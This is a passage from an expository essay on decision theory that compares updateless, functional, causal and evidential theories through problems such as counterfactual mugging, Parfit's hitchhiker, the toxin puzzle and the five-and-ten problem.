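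But that doesn't give her a reason to pay. In Newcomb's problem, someone who takes one box as if she had committed to it learns that she was in effect committed, and she is glad because the box is full. If she pays on heads, she likewise learns that she was in effect committed and would have collected on tails, but she is $100 poorer. If she refuses, she learns that she was never committed, and she keeps the money.

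### Gauthier's test

David Gauthier defended versions of the third step for two decades. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first needs help now and could return it next week, but he is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by keeping his word. His neighbour can tell whether a promise is sincere. If the first farmer believes he will have no good reason to help next week, he can't sincerely promise to, and both men harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about what counts as a good reason. The farmer wants his life to go well, but his way of deliberating prevents him from making a bargain that would make it go better.

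Gauthier applies the same reasoning to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay you $1 million at midnight if you then intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. Any payment comes before eight, so drinking gains you nothing. If you know this at midnight, you may be unable to form the intention. Gauthier points out that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin through a tube in your mouth, if that would convince the scholar. He argues that it must then be rational simply to decide to drink and then do so, since that gets you the same money and lets you sleep better.

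Gauthier's opponent agrees that you should make up your mind to drink, but not that you should then drink. Gauthier replies that a theory is mistaken if it forces a rational person to outwit her own rationality. He proposes that you should carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than you would have been with no such plan.

Here is how the test applies to several problems, assuming that the agent planned in advance to do what the best policy requires:

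| Situation | Carries out the plan | Had no plan | Gauthier's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin puzzle, next morning | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | nothing | drink |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | loses $1,000 | dies in the desert | pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, full box | $1,000,000 | probably $1,000 | leave the $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging, heads | ends with $0 | ends with $100 | refuse |
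| Bomb, after reading the note | burns to death | loses $100 | take Right |

The test permits paying the driver and doesn't require burning to death, a combination that many people will find attractive. But it can still require a gruesome act. If a predictor wakes only those sleepers who will later cut off a leg, they should cut, because carrying out the plan leaves them better off than never waking. Following the test also lowers an agent's expected winnings beforehand by $4,950, because a predictor who knows that she follows it will expect her to refuse on heads.

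Gauthier saw this problem. In one of his examples, exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20% chance of being worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. An unconditional promise has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so the farmer would like to make one, and the neighbour won't accept a promise that holds only if the farmer is lucky. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping his promise leaves him worse off than if he had made no bargain. The test then permits him to break the promise, so he can't sincerely make it.

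In earlier work, Gauthier held that the farmer should keep his word even then, because the promise was reasonable when he made it and he had foreseen the bad luck. That is close to the updateless position. Gauthier gave up this view because of threats that fail. Suppose a woman threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless her neighbour helps, and he calls her bluff. Carrying out the threat would now hurt them both. She has also learned that making the threat was a mistake, and Gauthier came to think that a rational person can't disregard this.

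He softened this result by applying the test to whole policies. A company that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. By the same reasoning, an agent who has met the coin-tosser many times and collected on tails could pay on heads, but an agent who meets him only once should refuse.

### Rational irrationality

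Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker's problem, rejected the third step. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

In a case named after the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, realizes that threats are now useless and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but it would be very odd to call the beatings rational just because they result from a useful state of mind.

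Gauthier argued that if a policy is rational, the acts it requires must be rational too. Parfit replies that the policy doesn't require the acts done in the drugged state. The state itself drives the robber away, and the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects".

The reply works for the drug because the robber responds to the man's state, not to anything he is going to do. It is less clear that the reply works for an accurate predictor. The driver in the desert is trying to find out whether the hitchhiker will pay, and hardly anyone who reaches the city refuses. Parfit could still say that the payment comes too late to cause the rescue, but treating it as a side effect for that reason relies on the causal way of comparing acts.

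Parfit aims his other main example at versions of Gauthier's view. Two people are on a desert island, and one tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first then threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit asks whether it is rational for the second to refuse and die.

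In his earliest work, Gauthier said that it was rational to act on a disposition if acquiring it had been a reasonable bet. He later required that acquiring it had actually made the person's life go better. Parfit changes the example to meet that condition: the disposition has already saved the man's life once, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The man is better off for having acquired the disposition, so on the revised view he should still keep the coconut and die within sight of his rescuers.

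Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be useful *at the time of acting*. That would save the man on the island, but it would also let the hitchhiker keep his money, since once he is in the city he no longer benefits from being someone who pays. Parfit finished the chapter in 1994 without taking *Assure and Threaten* into account, but the difficulty seems to remain. If past gains from a policy can justify a costly act now, they can apparently justify what the man on the island does.

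Schwarz draws a similar distinction in *On Functional Decision Theory*. His example is someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who knows that nobody will blackmail her again. FDT can tell her to refuse because people who refuse seldom receive such demands. Schwarz finds this insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He accepts that she may benefit from being the kind of person who refuses, but thinks this only shows that irrationality sometimes benefits people. He also concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

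Schwarz adds that an agent doesn't need a new decision theory to get most of the benefits. If she is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in to blackmail, CDT recommends refusing, and blackmailers who know this leave her alone. If she cares about the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma as much as herself, CDT recommends cooperating. These acts aren't costly to her, because she is getting what she wants. Pride won't make her leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem when the other box is full, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

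### Agents who cannot bind themselves

Gauthier's reasons apply only to someone who has made a plan. The same is true of resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent adopts the best available plan and follows it, even if another act later looks better. Neither view gives someone a reason to pay if she had never heard of the coin-tosser before he asked for her $100.

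*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) covers this case, starting from a puzzle by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, so CDT and EDT both recommend taking it. She takes them all and ends up at −9.

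Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's trouble on her inability to bind herself, not on decision theory. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would. The underlying idea, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

He rejects it because a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem. Her doing well in that problem doesn't make the advice she gets in this one any better. We might excuse a theory for leading Eve to disaster if every theory did, but some don't.

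The principle would also favour EDT over CDT. An evidential agent who could bind herself before seeing the transparent boxes would get the million, so the principle excuses her failure to get it when she cannot. But if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, a causal agent gains nothing by binding herself to one box, because she cannot influence the forecast. The principle therefore does not excuse CDT.

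A less fantastic example than the apple adapts Death in Damascus, in which Death will probably be waiting in whichever city a man chooses. The man is in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, and in five hours jackals will come for anyone still outside. Each step towards a city makes him more confident that Death is waiting there, so under CDT he turns back. He wanders for four hours, hungry and thirsty, and then hurries to whichever city is nearer. If he could have bound himself to either city at the start, he would have avoided the four hours of wandering.

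Meacham's alternative is called cohesive decision theory. A strategy s assigns an act to every decision the agent might face, and its value is

Σ c₀(w : s) × u(w)

The sum runs over the possible worlds w, and u(w) is how much the agent wants w. The term c₀(w : s) is the probability of w on the supposition that she follows s, using her probabilities from before she learned anything. She finds the best strategy and performs the act it assigns to her present situation. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do, whether or not she ever thought about it. The theory has two forms, because the supposition can be causal or evidential. The evidential form closely resembles the updateless EDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe.

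People often ask Meacham why an agent should care what looked reasonable by her initial probabilities. He replies that if by "reasonable" they mean having the highest expected utility by her present probabilities, they are assuming the theory he rejects. If they are asking why anyone should believe his theory, he answers that it gives the intuitively correct advice. That answer is fair for Eve and the man in the desert, but much less helpful for Bomb, where few people find it intuitive to take the box that will burn them to death.

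### Paying not to know

Defenders of updateless theories have other arguments for the third step. One is that an ideal agent should never have to pay to avoid information. An evidential agent about to face transparent boxes would pay to be blindfolded. In Arntzenius's betting problem, Mary loses an average of 70 cents a game if she hears the predictor's announcement, but would make an average of 70 cents by backing the Yankees without hearing it. Before the season starts, she would therefore pay up to $1.40 a game for earplugs.

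Mary can't plan to ignore the announcement, because she knows she will act on it once she hears it. An updateless agent can hear the announcement and bet on the Yankees anyway.

This advantage holds only if nobody responds just because she has looked. If a robber shoots witnesses who have seen his face, an updateless agent will look away like everyone else.

Using the argument to show that an agent should pay on heads raises a further problem. Mary wants earplugs because she foresees what she will do if she hears the predictor, and buying them is a way of binding herself. A critic who thinks it rational to bind oneself but irrational to act as if bound will say that Mary should buy the earplugs beforehand but, if she hears the announcement anyway, should use it. So the argument shows again that updating has a disadvantage, but not that someone who already has the information should ignore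 it.

### Whether a theory should endorse itself

In 1982, Brian Skyrms asked which decision rules would recommend themselves to an agent choosing a rule for all her future decisions. Meacham makes the question precise by comparing the strategy an agent will follow under a rule with the strategies that rule ranks highest. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change what they want or give in to temptation, because any rule might advise such agents to restrict their own future choices.

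EDT and CDT both fail because an agent who follows either theory can prefer, beforehand, to follow a different rule. An evidential agent who expects to face transparent boxes would rather follow a rule that takes one box. A causal agent who expects to meet Satan would rather follow a rule that stops at a hundred pieces of his apple.

Yudkowsky calls a theory that passes this kind of test reflectively consistent, and treats passing as a requirement. But CDT's recommendation to switch to a rival doesn't show that the rival is right. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection to a similar argument by Gauthier. Suppose theory S implies that we should believe a conflicting theory G. S doesn't support G in either case, because if S is true, G is false, and if S is false, its advice about what to believe gives us no reason to believe G.

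A defender can reply that she only wants to show that someone who accepts CDT can't comfortably keep it, not to derive her own theory from it. That is a real objection to CDT, but a causal agent who revised her own rule wouldn't adopt FDT. If she revised it on Monday, she would commit to taking one box from any predictor who examined her from then on, but both boxes from one who had examined her on Sunday, because the revision couldn't influence that earlier forecast.

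The result also depends on how she judges the candidate rules. If she asks which rule will give her the highest expected payoff at each later decision, given what she will then know, EDT recommends itself. She arrives at an updateless rule only if she judges later decisions by the probabilities she has now. A critic who denies that earlier probabilities should govern later decisions would expect an updateless theory to pass this test, because the test assumes that they should.

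### Caring about the branch that did not happen

An agent would have a more direct reason to pay on heads if she cared about what happens on tails. She would be giving up $100 so that the person she would have been on tails could have $10,000. Someone with those preferences should certainly pay, but it is hard to see why everyone should have them, particularly people who think nothing exists in the other branch.

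An agent can also plan to pay and then refuse without changing her preferences. Suppose she only ever wants money in the branch that turns out to be real. Before the toss she doesn't know which branch that is, so she values the policy of paying at $5,050. After the coin lands heads, she still wants money only in the real branch, and refusing gets her more of it.

Defenders find it strange that learning how the coin landed should change her mind. When she made her plan, she considered heads and decided that she should pay in that case. Since then, she has learned only that the coin landed heads. Someone who plans to do something "even if it rains" and then abandons the plan because it rains has usually made a mistake, either in the plan or in the change of mind.

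The critic answers that this plan was unusual. The agent's only reason for paying on heads was what she might gain on tails, and she loses that reason when she learns that the coin landed heads.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Leong and cousin_it's symmetrical version of the coin problem seems to answer that critic. The predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. These are her gains under each policy if the predictor never errs:

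| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pays on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pays on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuses on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A causal agent who has seen how the coin landed refuses either way and gets nothing. In this problem, even an agent who cares only about the real branch forgoes $9,900 if she ignores what she would have done in the unreal one, so branches that didn't happen can affect what an agent gets.

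But someone can accept this, pay here and still refuse in counterfactual mugging. She faces nearly identical choices on heads and tails, so she can treat her decision on heads as a guide to what she would have decided on tails. Let r be the probability that the two decisions match. Having seen heads, she expects r × $10,000 − $100 if she pays and (1 − r) × $10,000 if she refuses, so paying is better when r is above 50.5%. She reasons like someone who cooperates with an imperfect copy. She has updated on the coin and wants money only in the real branch. She pays here because she expects to collect money in that branch, and she can refuse in counterfactual mugging because there is none to collect on heads.

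Making the sides less alike, say by asking for $200 on tails, hardly blocks this reasoning, since someone willing to pay $100 for a good chance of $10,000 will probably also pay $200. We would have to stipulate that her decision on one side is no guide to her decision on the other. She could then find a reason to pay only by comparing whole policies.

Even that comparison doesn't carry over. In the symmetrical problem, paying on both sides beats refusing on both, however the coin lands. Everyone can prefer the first policy without deciding how much each branch matters. In counterfactual mugging, the gains are:

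| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pays on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Refuses on heads | $0 | $0 |

Neither policy does better on both outcomes of the toss. An agent who prefers paying has to let a gain on tails make up for a loss on heads, and someone who has seen heads will ask why tails should still count. The symmetrical problem shows that evaluating each act separately can be a mistake, but not that the agent should keep weighting the branches as she did before the toss.

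### Attempts at a truce

Some people sympathetic to updateless theory would give up the claim that paying is rational in the usual sense and describe it as loyalty to one's past self. A person can resolve today to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. If a predictor later asks her for $100, she pays because she resolved to, much as someone gets up at six because she told herself to the night before. She doesn't have to believe that paying changes the past or benefits anyone in another branch.

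This makes the payment easier to understand but doesn't settle the disagreement. If she values loyalty so much that breaking her resolution would feel worse than losing the money, she is like Schwarz's proud blackmail victim. CDT would then recommend paying, and paying would no longer leave her worse off by her own values. If she doesn't value loyalty that much, she still needs a reason to keep the resolution. Gauthier's toxin drinker also had trouble forming an intention that she expected to have good reason to abandon, and telling her in advance that carrying it out will be irrational doesn't help. Some updateless theorists reject the offer for a different reason. They think "rational" means what one ought to do, so they don't want to call paying irrational.

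Another proposal is that the theories address different questions. CDT and EDT are about which act is best for someone in a given situation, while updateless theories are about which policy is best. On this view, the best policy for the hitchhiker includes paying, even though the best act once in the city is to keep the money.

This division describes the calculations accurately, but the hitchhiker must either pay or not, and both answers are meant to tell him which to do. Updateless theorists also object that it treats one person as a series of separate advisees who share a body. An agent's parts mostly work towards shared purposes, as when a shark's skin helps it swim towards its food, so good advice should not set one part against another.

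The hitchhiker's case illustrates this conflict. If death is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000 and the driver is right 99% of the time, a policy of paying is worth $979,010 more to him than a policy of refusing. In the desert, CDT therefore recommends spending up to that much on a device that will force him to pay later, provided he gets it before the driver makes up her mind. Once he is in the city, the same theory recommends spending up to $1,000 to have the device removed.

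The objection has less force for counterfactual mugging. Its defenders allow that an agent might care only about the branch that turns out to be real, and might let the coin decide whose interests she serves. Her purposes on heads would then differ from those she would have had on tails, so refusing to pay would not put her in conflict with herself. The hitchhiker can't give this defence, because he is in the same branch in the desert and in the city. He wants the same life to go well in both places, and the policy of paying has already saved it.

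## When a prediction or a copy depends on the choice

The hitchhiker's policy of paying saves his life only if the driver would have judged him differently had his policy been to refuse. If she picked up everyone who wore a hat, his policy would not affect the rescue, and FDT would recommend keeping the $1,000. Every calculation in favour of a costly act depends on the assumption that a forecast or a copy's choice would have been different if the agent's computation had given another output. TDT, UDT and FDT therefore all need a way to determine what would have been different. This is hard because a computation has only one possible output for given inputs.

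### Calculators and a scribe

Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems computing the same function both subjunctively depend on it. Yudkowsky's example is a pair of calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will almost certainly show 7336 too, even if its design is different. The match isn't guaranteed, because a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. Similarly, the link between a choice and a prediction of it is weaker when the predictor is imperfect.

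Cause and effect is a special case of dependence. If a scribe copies what a calculator displays, she would have written something else had it displayed something else. But dependence doesn't have to be causal. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still give the same answers to the same sums.

A chance match between two things doesn't make one depend on the other. Suppose the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. A follower of FDT treats a good forecast like a second calculator's answer, and the smoking lesion like the colour of the calculator in Tokyo.

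### Supposing the impossible

A follower of FDT, like a TDT agent, has to suppose that her computation gives an output it could not have given. A conditional that begins with an impossibility is called a counterpossible. The standard account of counterfactuals, by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, makes all counterpossibles trivially true, so it can't help her compare her options. Some philosophers have tried to improve the account by adding impossible worlds, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent contribution to the field.

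Schwarz has three worries about relying on such suppositions. First, mathematicians use them in proofs by contradiction, where anything follows from a false statement. By that standard, if FDT recommended both boxes, the closed box would be empty, but it would also hold a million dollars and a round square. Second, an agent who makes the supposition presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false, so her beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. Third, if she supposes that FDT gives a different answer in this problem, it is unclear whether she can assume that its answers to all other problems stay the same.

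Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. An agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change, and people seem to manage that. The comparison with conjectures works well for an agent who hasn't yet decided, but less well for one who already knows she will take one box, because she has to suppose something she knows is impossible.

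She can't avoid the impossible supposition by imagining that she uses a different decision function. The predictor modelled her actual function, so she would still have to imagine it making its forecast as if that function behaved like the other one. Schwarz suggests that she suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is possible. That should work for a predictor who has examined her. But it isn't obvious why her being a different kind of agent would change a copy in another room, so she might go back to defecting, as a follower of updateless CDT does.

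Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operation that revises an agent's beliefs to fit any logical statement, true or false. They couldn't define one, so their formula takes a graph of the dependencies as given. Pearl has explained how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of functional decision theory (FDT).

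Schwarz's example of a man deciding whether to have children shows how much FDT's recommendation can depend on the graph. The man knows that children would make him miserable, though he would still rather exist than not. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and probably followed FDT. Suppose his life is worth 100 to him without children and 40 with them, and he is 70% sure that his father followed FDT. If FDT recommends having children, he gets 40. If it recommends against, there is a 70% chance that he was never born, so his expected value is 0.3 × 100 = 30. FDT therefore recommends that a man who already exists make himself miserable in order to exist. It recommends this costly act even though there is no predictor, because the graph connects his decision to his father's.

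### The five-and-ten problem

Impossible suppositions can cause trouble even for an agent who is alone with two banknotes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Its world is a program too, and each has access to the other's code:

```
agent:  search for a proof of a statement of the form
        "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y"
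        if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take $5
        otherwise, take $10

world:  pay the agent whatever it takes
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5, though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent finds it, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
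2. This makes P true. The agent takes $5 and gets $5, so the first half is true. The second half is true because formal logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this as well, since it has the code of both programs.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, anyone who can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P.
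5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent turns down the $10 because it believes that taking it would yield nothing, and that belief is true only because the agent turns down the $10. More thinking doesn't help, since the reasoning is valid. An agent that tries short proofs first and acts on whatever it learns will take the $10, because the proof that each note is worth its face value is short. But if someone rewrites the world's program to be more convoluted while keeping the same payouts, the spurious proof can become the shortest one.

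*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes one remedy, in which the agent is willing to act contrary to any proof that it will take a particular act. If it found a proof that it would take the $5, it would take the $10, so a system that proves only true statements can't contain such a proof. The problem also arises outside decision theory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and offers two replacements.

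Löb's theorem can also help an agent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that read each other's code before they play. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate, even if their code differs. In this narrow setting, at least, one can say exactly how one agent's choice depends logically on another's.

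### A predictor who knows only where the agent comes from

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that a predictor can forecast a choice without modelling the agent's reasoning. It might know only whether she is Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. Or it might have painted the transparent box her favourite colour to make it hard to leave behind. FDT would presumably treat such forecasts as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of FDT's appeal, because the intuition in favour of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

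*Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts that verdict for a similar case. If 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, a blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both.

A numerical example supports this answer. Suppose half the players are Scottish and half are English, 90% of the Scots and 10% of the English take one box, and the predictor fills the closed box for every Scot and for none of the English. The predictor is then right 90% of the time.

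| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, nationality unknown to the player | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| EDT, player knows she is Scottish | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| EDT, player knows she is English | $0 | $1,000 |
| FDT, nationality unknown to the player | $500,000 | $501,000 |

EDT and FDT disagree only if the player doesn't know her own nationality. An Englishwoman who takes one box gets nothing, and no earlier commitment would have changed that, so the case is more like the smoking lesion than Newcomb's problem. MacAskill is right that FDT recommends taking both boxes here, but someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem because that policy was worth adopting in advance has no reason to object to this recommendation.

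It is harder to say which predictors count as crude. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death may use an appointment book to look up where a man will be, without knowing anything about how he thinks. Levinstein and Soares say that if the book is reliable, its entry depends on the man's decision function. This seems to differ from predicting by eye colour because the book would still have been right if he had decided otherwise. But to know that, one must already know what would have been different, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

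In a comment on MacAskill's post, Demski considers cases in between. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this is why they and the agent take both boxes. If she had decided to take only one box, those Scots might have done the same, but the forecast would probably have changed very little.

Whether FDT recommends a costly act therefore depends on the predictor's method. If the predictor relies on nationality, a follower of FDT takes both transparent boxes, and she takes Right in the Bomb case. If the driver in the desert relies on the hitchhiker's accent, a hitchhiker who follows FDT keeps the fare. Neal argues for taking both boxes in Newcomb problems that someone could actually stage, where forecasts are just good enough for EDT to recommend one box. FDT might well also recommend both boxes wherever such a forecast rests on statistics about people like the player,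 so in practice it may recommend few costly acts.

### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill's second objection starts with a physical condition, much like the lesion, that inclines people to take one box and also, by some blind mechanism, puts money in the closed box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the mechanism is replaced by a person who notices the condition, infers that the player will probably take one box, and puts the money in the box, a defender of FDT would presumably recommend taking one box. But it seems arbitrary that a go-between should matter so much. There are also many intermediate cases, in which the go-between only half understands what he is doing, or the condition becomes slightly more like a reasoning predictor at each step. At some point a tiny physical change would have to reverse FDT's recommendation.

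Vaniver replies that adding a go-between doesn't make the condition depend on the player's decision, so she should take both boxes either way. He and Demski also point out that sudden switches are ordinary. If a hotel raises its price a penny at a time, at some point a guest will choose the hotel next door.

The guest, however, is almost indifferent when he switches. If dependence were all or nothing, the player would go from losing $1,000 by taking one box to gaining most of a million. She can avoid this jump if she is unsure whether the forecast depends on her. Suppose she gives probability p to its depending on her, and that it is always right if it does. Taking one box then has an expected gain of p × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she is indifferent at p = 0.1% and switches there. She probably reaches that probability early in MacAskill's series, well before anything that looks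 like a full predictor.

In the Bomb case, doubt about how the predictor works has the opposite effect. Let q be the agent's probability that the bomb's location depends on something like her nationality, and suppose that the bomb would then be in Left half the time. If burning to death is as bad for her as losing a trillion dollars, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of q × $500 billion, compared with about $100 for Right. She takes Left only if q is below one in five billion. MacAskill stipulates that the predictor ran a simulation of her, so FDT still recommends Left in his version. Outside a thought experiment, hardly anyone could be that sure how a predictor works.

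Some conditions are hard to classify even with complete information. In a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares treat psychopathy as a matter of how a person would decide, so it depends on her decision function, and FDT recommends not pressing the button. They allow that psychopathy could instead be treated as bypassing her reasoning, like a lesion, in which case FDT's recommendation might differ.

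### The foreign calculator

Assigning a probability to dependence makes sense only if there is a fact about what depends on what, and MacAskill doubts that there is. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours doesn't and omits it where ours does. For 2 + 3, it displays "−5". It might be calculating the negative of the sum, or it might be calculating the same sum as ours, with "−" meaning "positive" in that country. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machine itself determines which. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether the predictor's simulation ran the agent's algorithm, and FDT recommends one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

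A loose standard for what counts as running the agent's algorithm makes this problem worse. If some process in the US economy happened to match the algorithm's steps, imagining a different output would mean imagining a different economy, and that difference could easily matter more to her than what is in the boxes.

One commenter answers that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each output of one translates into exactly one output of the other, and that this is all FDT needs. A simulation that answers "deux boîtes" is as good as one that answers "two boxes". This is convincing for a predictor, because whatever the words mean, it fills the box when it gets the answer that comes up if the agent would take one box. But the reply doesn't rule out the accidental match with the economy. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must rule it out, and calls this one of the main obstacles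 to finding such an account. He adds that he needs facts about which computations are running for a reason apart from decision theory, because he thinks they determine whether a creature is suffering, but this will not persuade anyone who rejects that view of the mind.

Demski also argued at first that CDT has the same problem, because physics is mathematics and so physical suppositions are ultimately mathematical ones. He withdrew the argument after another commenter objected that we can ask what would happen if a physical system were suddenly in a different state without supposing anything mathematically false. So for now, FDT needs more explanation than CDT does.

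### Which correlations survive self-knowledge

An evidential agent only needs to estimate how likely the closed box is to be full given her act. She doesn't need to know whether two machines run the same algorithm, which is much of the reason MacDermott and colleagues recommend updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT.

However, as the table of Scots and English showed, a correlation can disappear once she learns more about herself. The tickle defence relies on this to let her smoke, but with enough self-knowledge she also loses the correlation in Newcomb's problem. An extreme case is a program that has its own code and can work out everything that follows from it. It knows what it will do, so the formula can't assign a value to any other act. Demski says defenders of EDT must either deal with such cases or show that no agent running on a computer can be in one.

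If the agent isn't certain what she will do, the formula gives a number, but the cosmic ray problem showed that the number may be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant consider making her act at random at occasional moments she can't foresee, so that she learns what each act leads to. They test the idea on an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her code. A single random theft might benefit her, because the interviewer can't foresee it or might excuse it as an anomaly, but if she were disposed to steal routinely, she would never get the job.

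Random trials also lead an evidential agent to CDT's answer in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that she normally takes one box, but a random impulse makes her take both. The predictor didn't foresee the impulse, so she finds $1,001,000. Taking both boxes now has the higher payoff in her records, and once she does so regularly, the predictor leaves the closed box empty. If another impulse then makes her take one box, she gets nothing, so she has no reason to change back.

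Recent formal work has mostly avoided logical impossibilities. Sjölander defines EDT and CDT using equations for cause and effect, and proposes a "personal decision theory" in which an agent chooses the act that is best for her according to her own model. Under certain assumptions, this theory gives the best results of any that could be imposed on a whole population, for example through education. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) holds that both CDT and EDT misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem, and studies learning agents that prepare for the worst case.

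*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) deals most directly with self-knowledge. Its agents assign probabilities to whole universes, each of which includes the agent's own behaviour, and treat their own acts as evidence about which universe they are in. An agent can value an act only if she gives it some probability, so the hypotheses include a universe where everything happens at random. She might also expect others to resemble her, because she gives more probability to universes with short descriptions, and two similar agents take less information to describe than two unrelated ones. The paper leaves FDT aside, partly because FDT is hard to formalise in this setting.

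An agent who follows evidential decision theory might cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose she thinks there are two equally likely universes. In one, she and the other prisoner each cooperate 90% of the time, and in the other, they each defect 90% of the time. Within each universe their choices are independent. If she cooperates, she is probably in the first universe, so the chance that the other prisoner cooperates is 82%. If she defects, it is 18%. If each prisoner gets $1,000,000 when the other cooperates, plus $1,000 for defecting, her expected payoff is $820,000 from cooperating and $181,000 from defecting. Her reason for cooperating could fade as she learned which universe she was in, because her choice would then be weaker evidence of the other prisoner's.

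If they play repeatedly and she looks only one round ahead, she defects after three rounds in which both cooperate. By then she is so sure of being in the first universe that she would learn almost nothing from one more choice. Her reason to cooperate would last longer if she believed the other prisoner always did exactly what she did.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents give some probability to the true universe, their predictions of what actually happens become accurate. Each agent's policy is then nearly the best one *according to the agent's own beliefs*. But an agent's experience doesn't correct a false belief about an act it never tries, so it may keep avoiding an act that would have served it better.

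## How much knowledge an updateless agent should set aside

An updateless agent compares policies by the probabilities she held before she learned anything. In the puzzles so far, those probabilities were given, such as a fair coin or a predictor that erred once in a hundred cases. Outside a puzzle, she has to decide how much of her knowledge to set aside. The more she sets aside, the more branches she has to weigh, including some that she now knows were never possible.

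### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Vladimir Nesov replaced the coin in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical fact. The predictor works out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks her for $100.

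Before she knows the digit, the agent gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing, just as with the coin. Once she knows it, paying looks even stranger than it did with the coin, because the coin could have landed the other way but the digit could not have been odd. Nesov argues that this difference is an illusion, since in both cases she changes one piece of knowledge in her picture of the world and works out what would follow.

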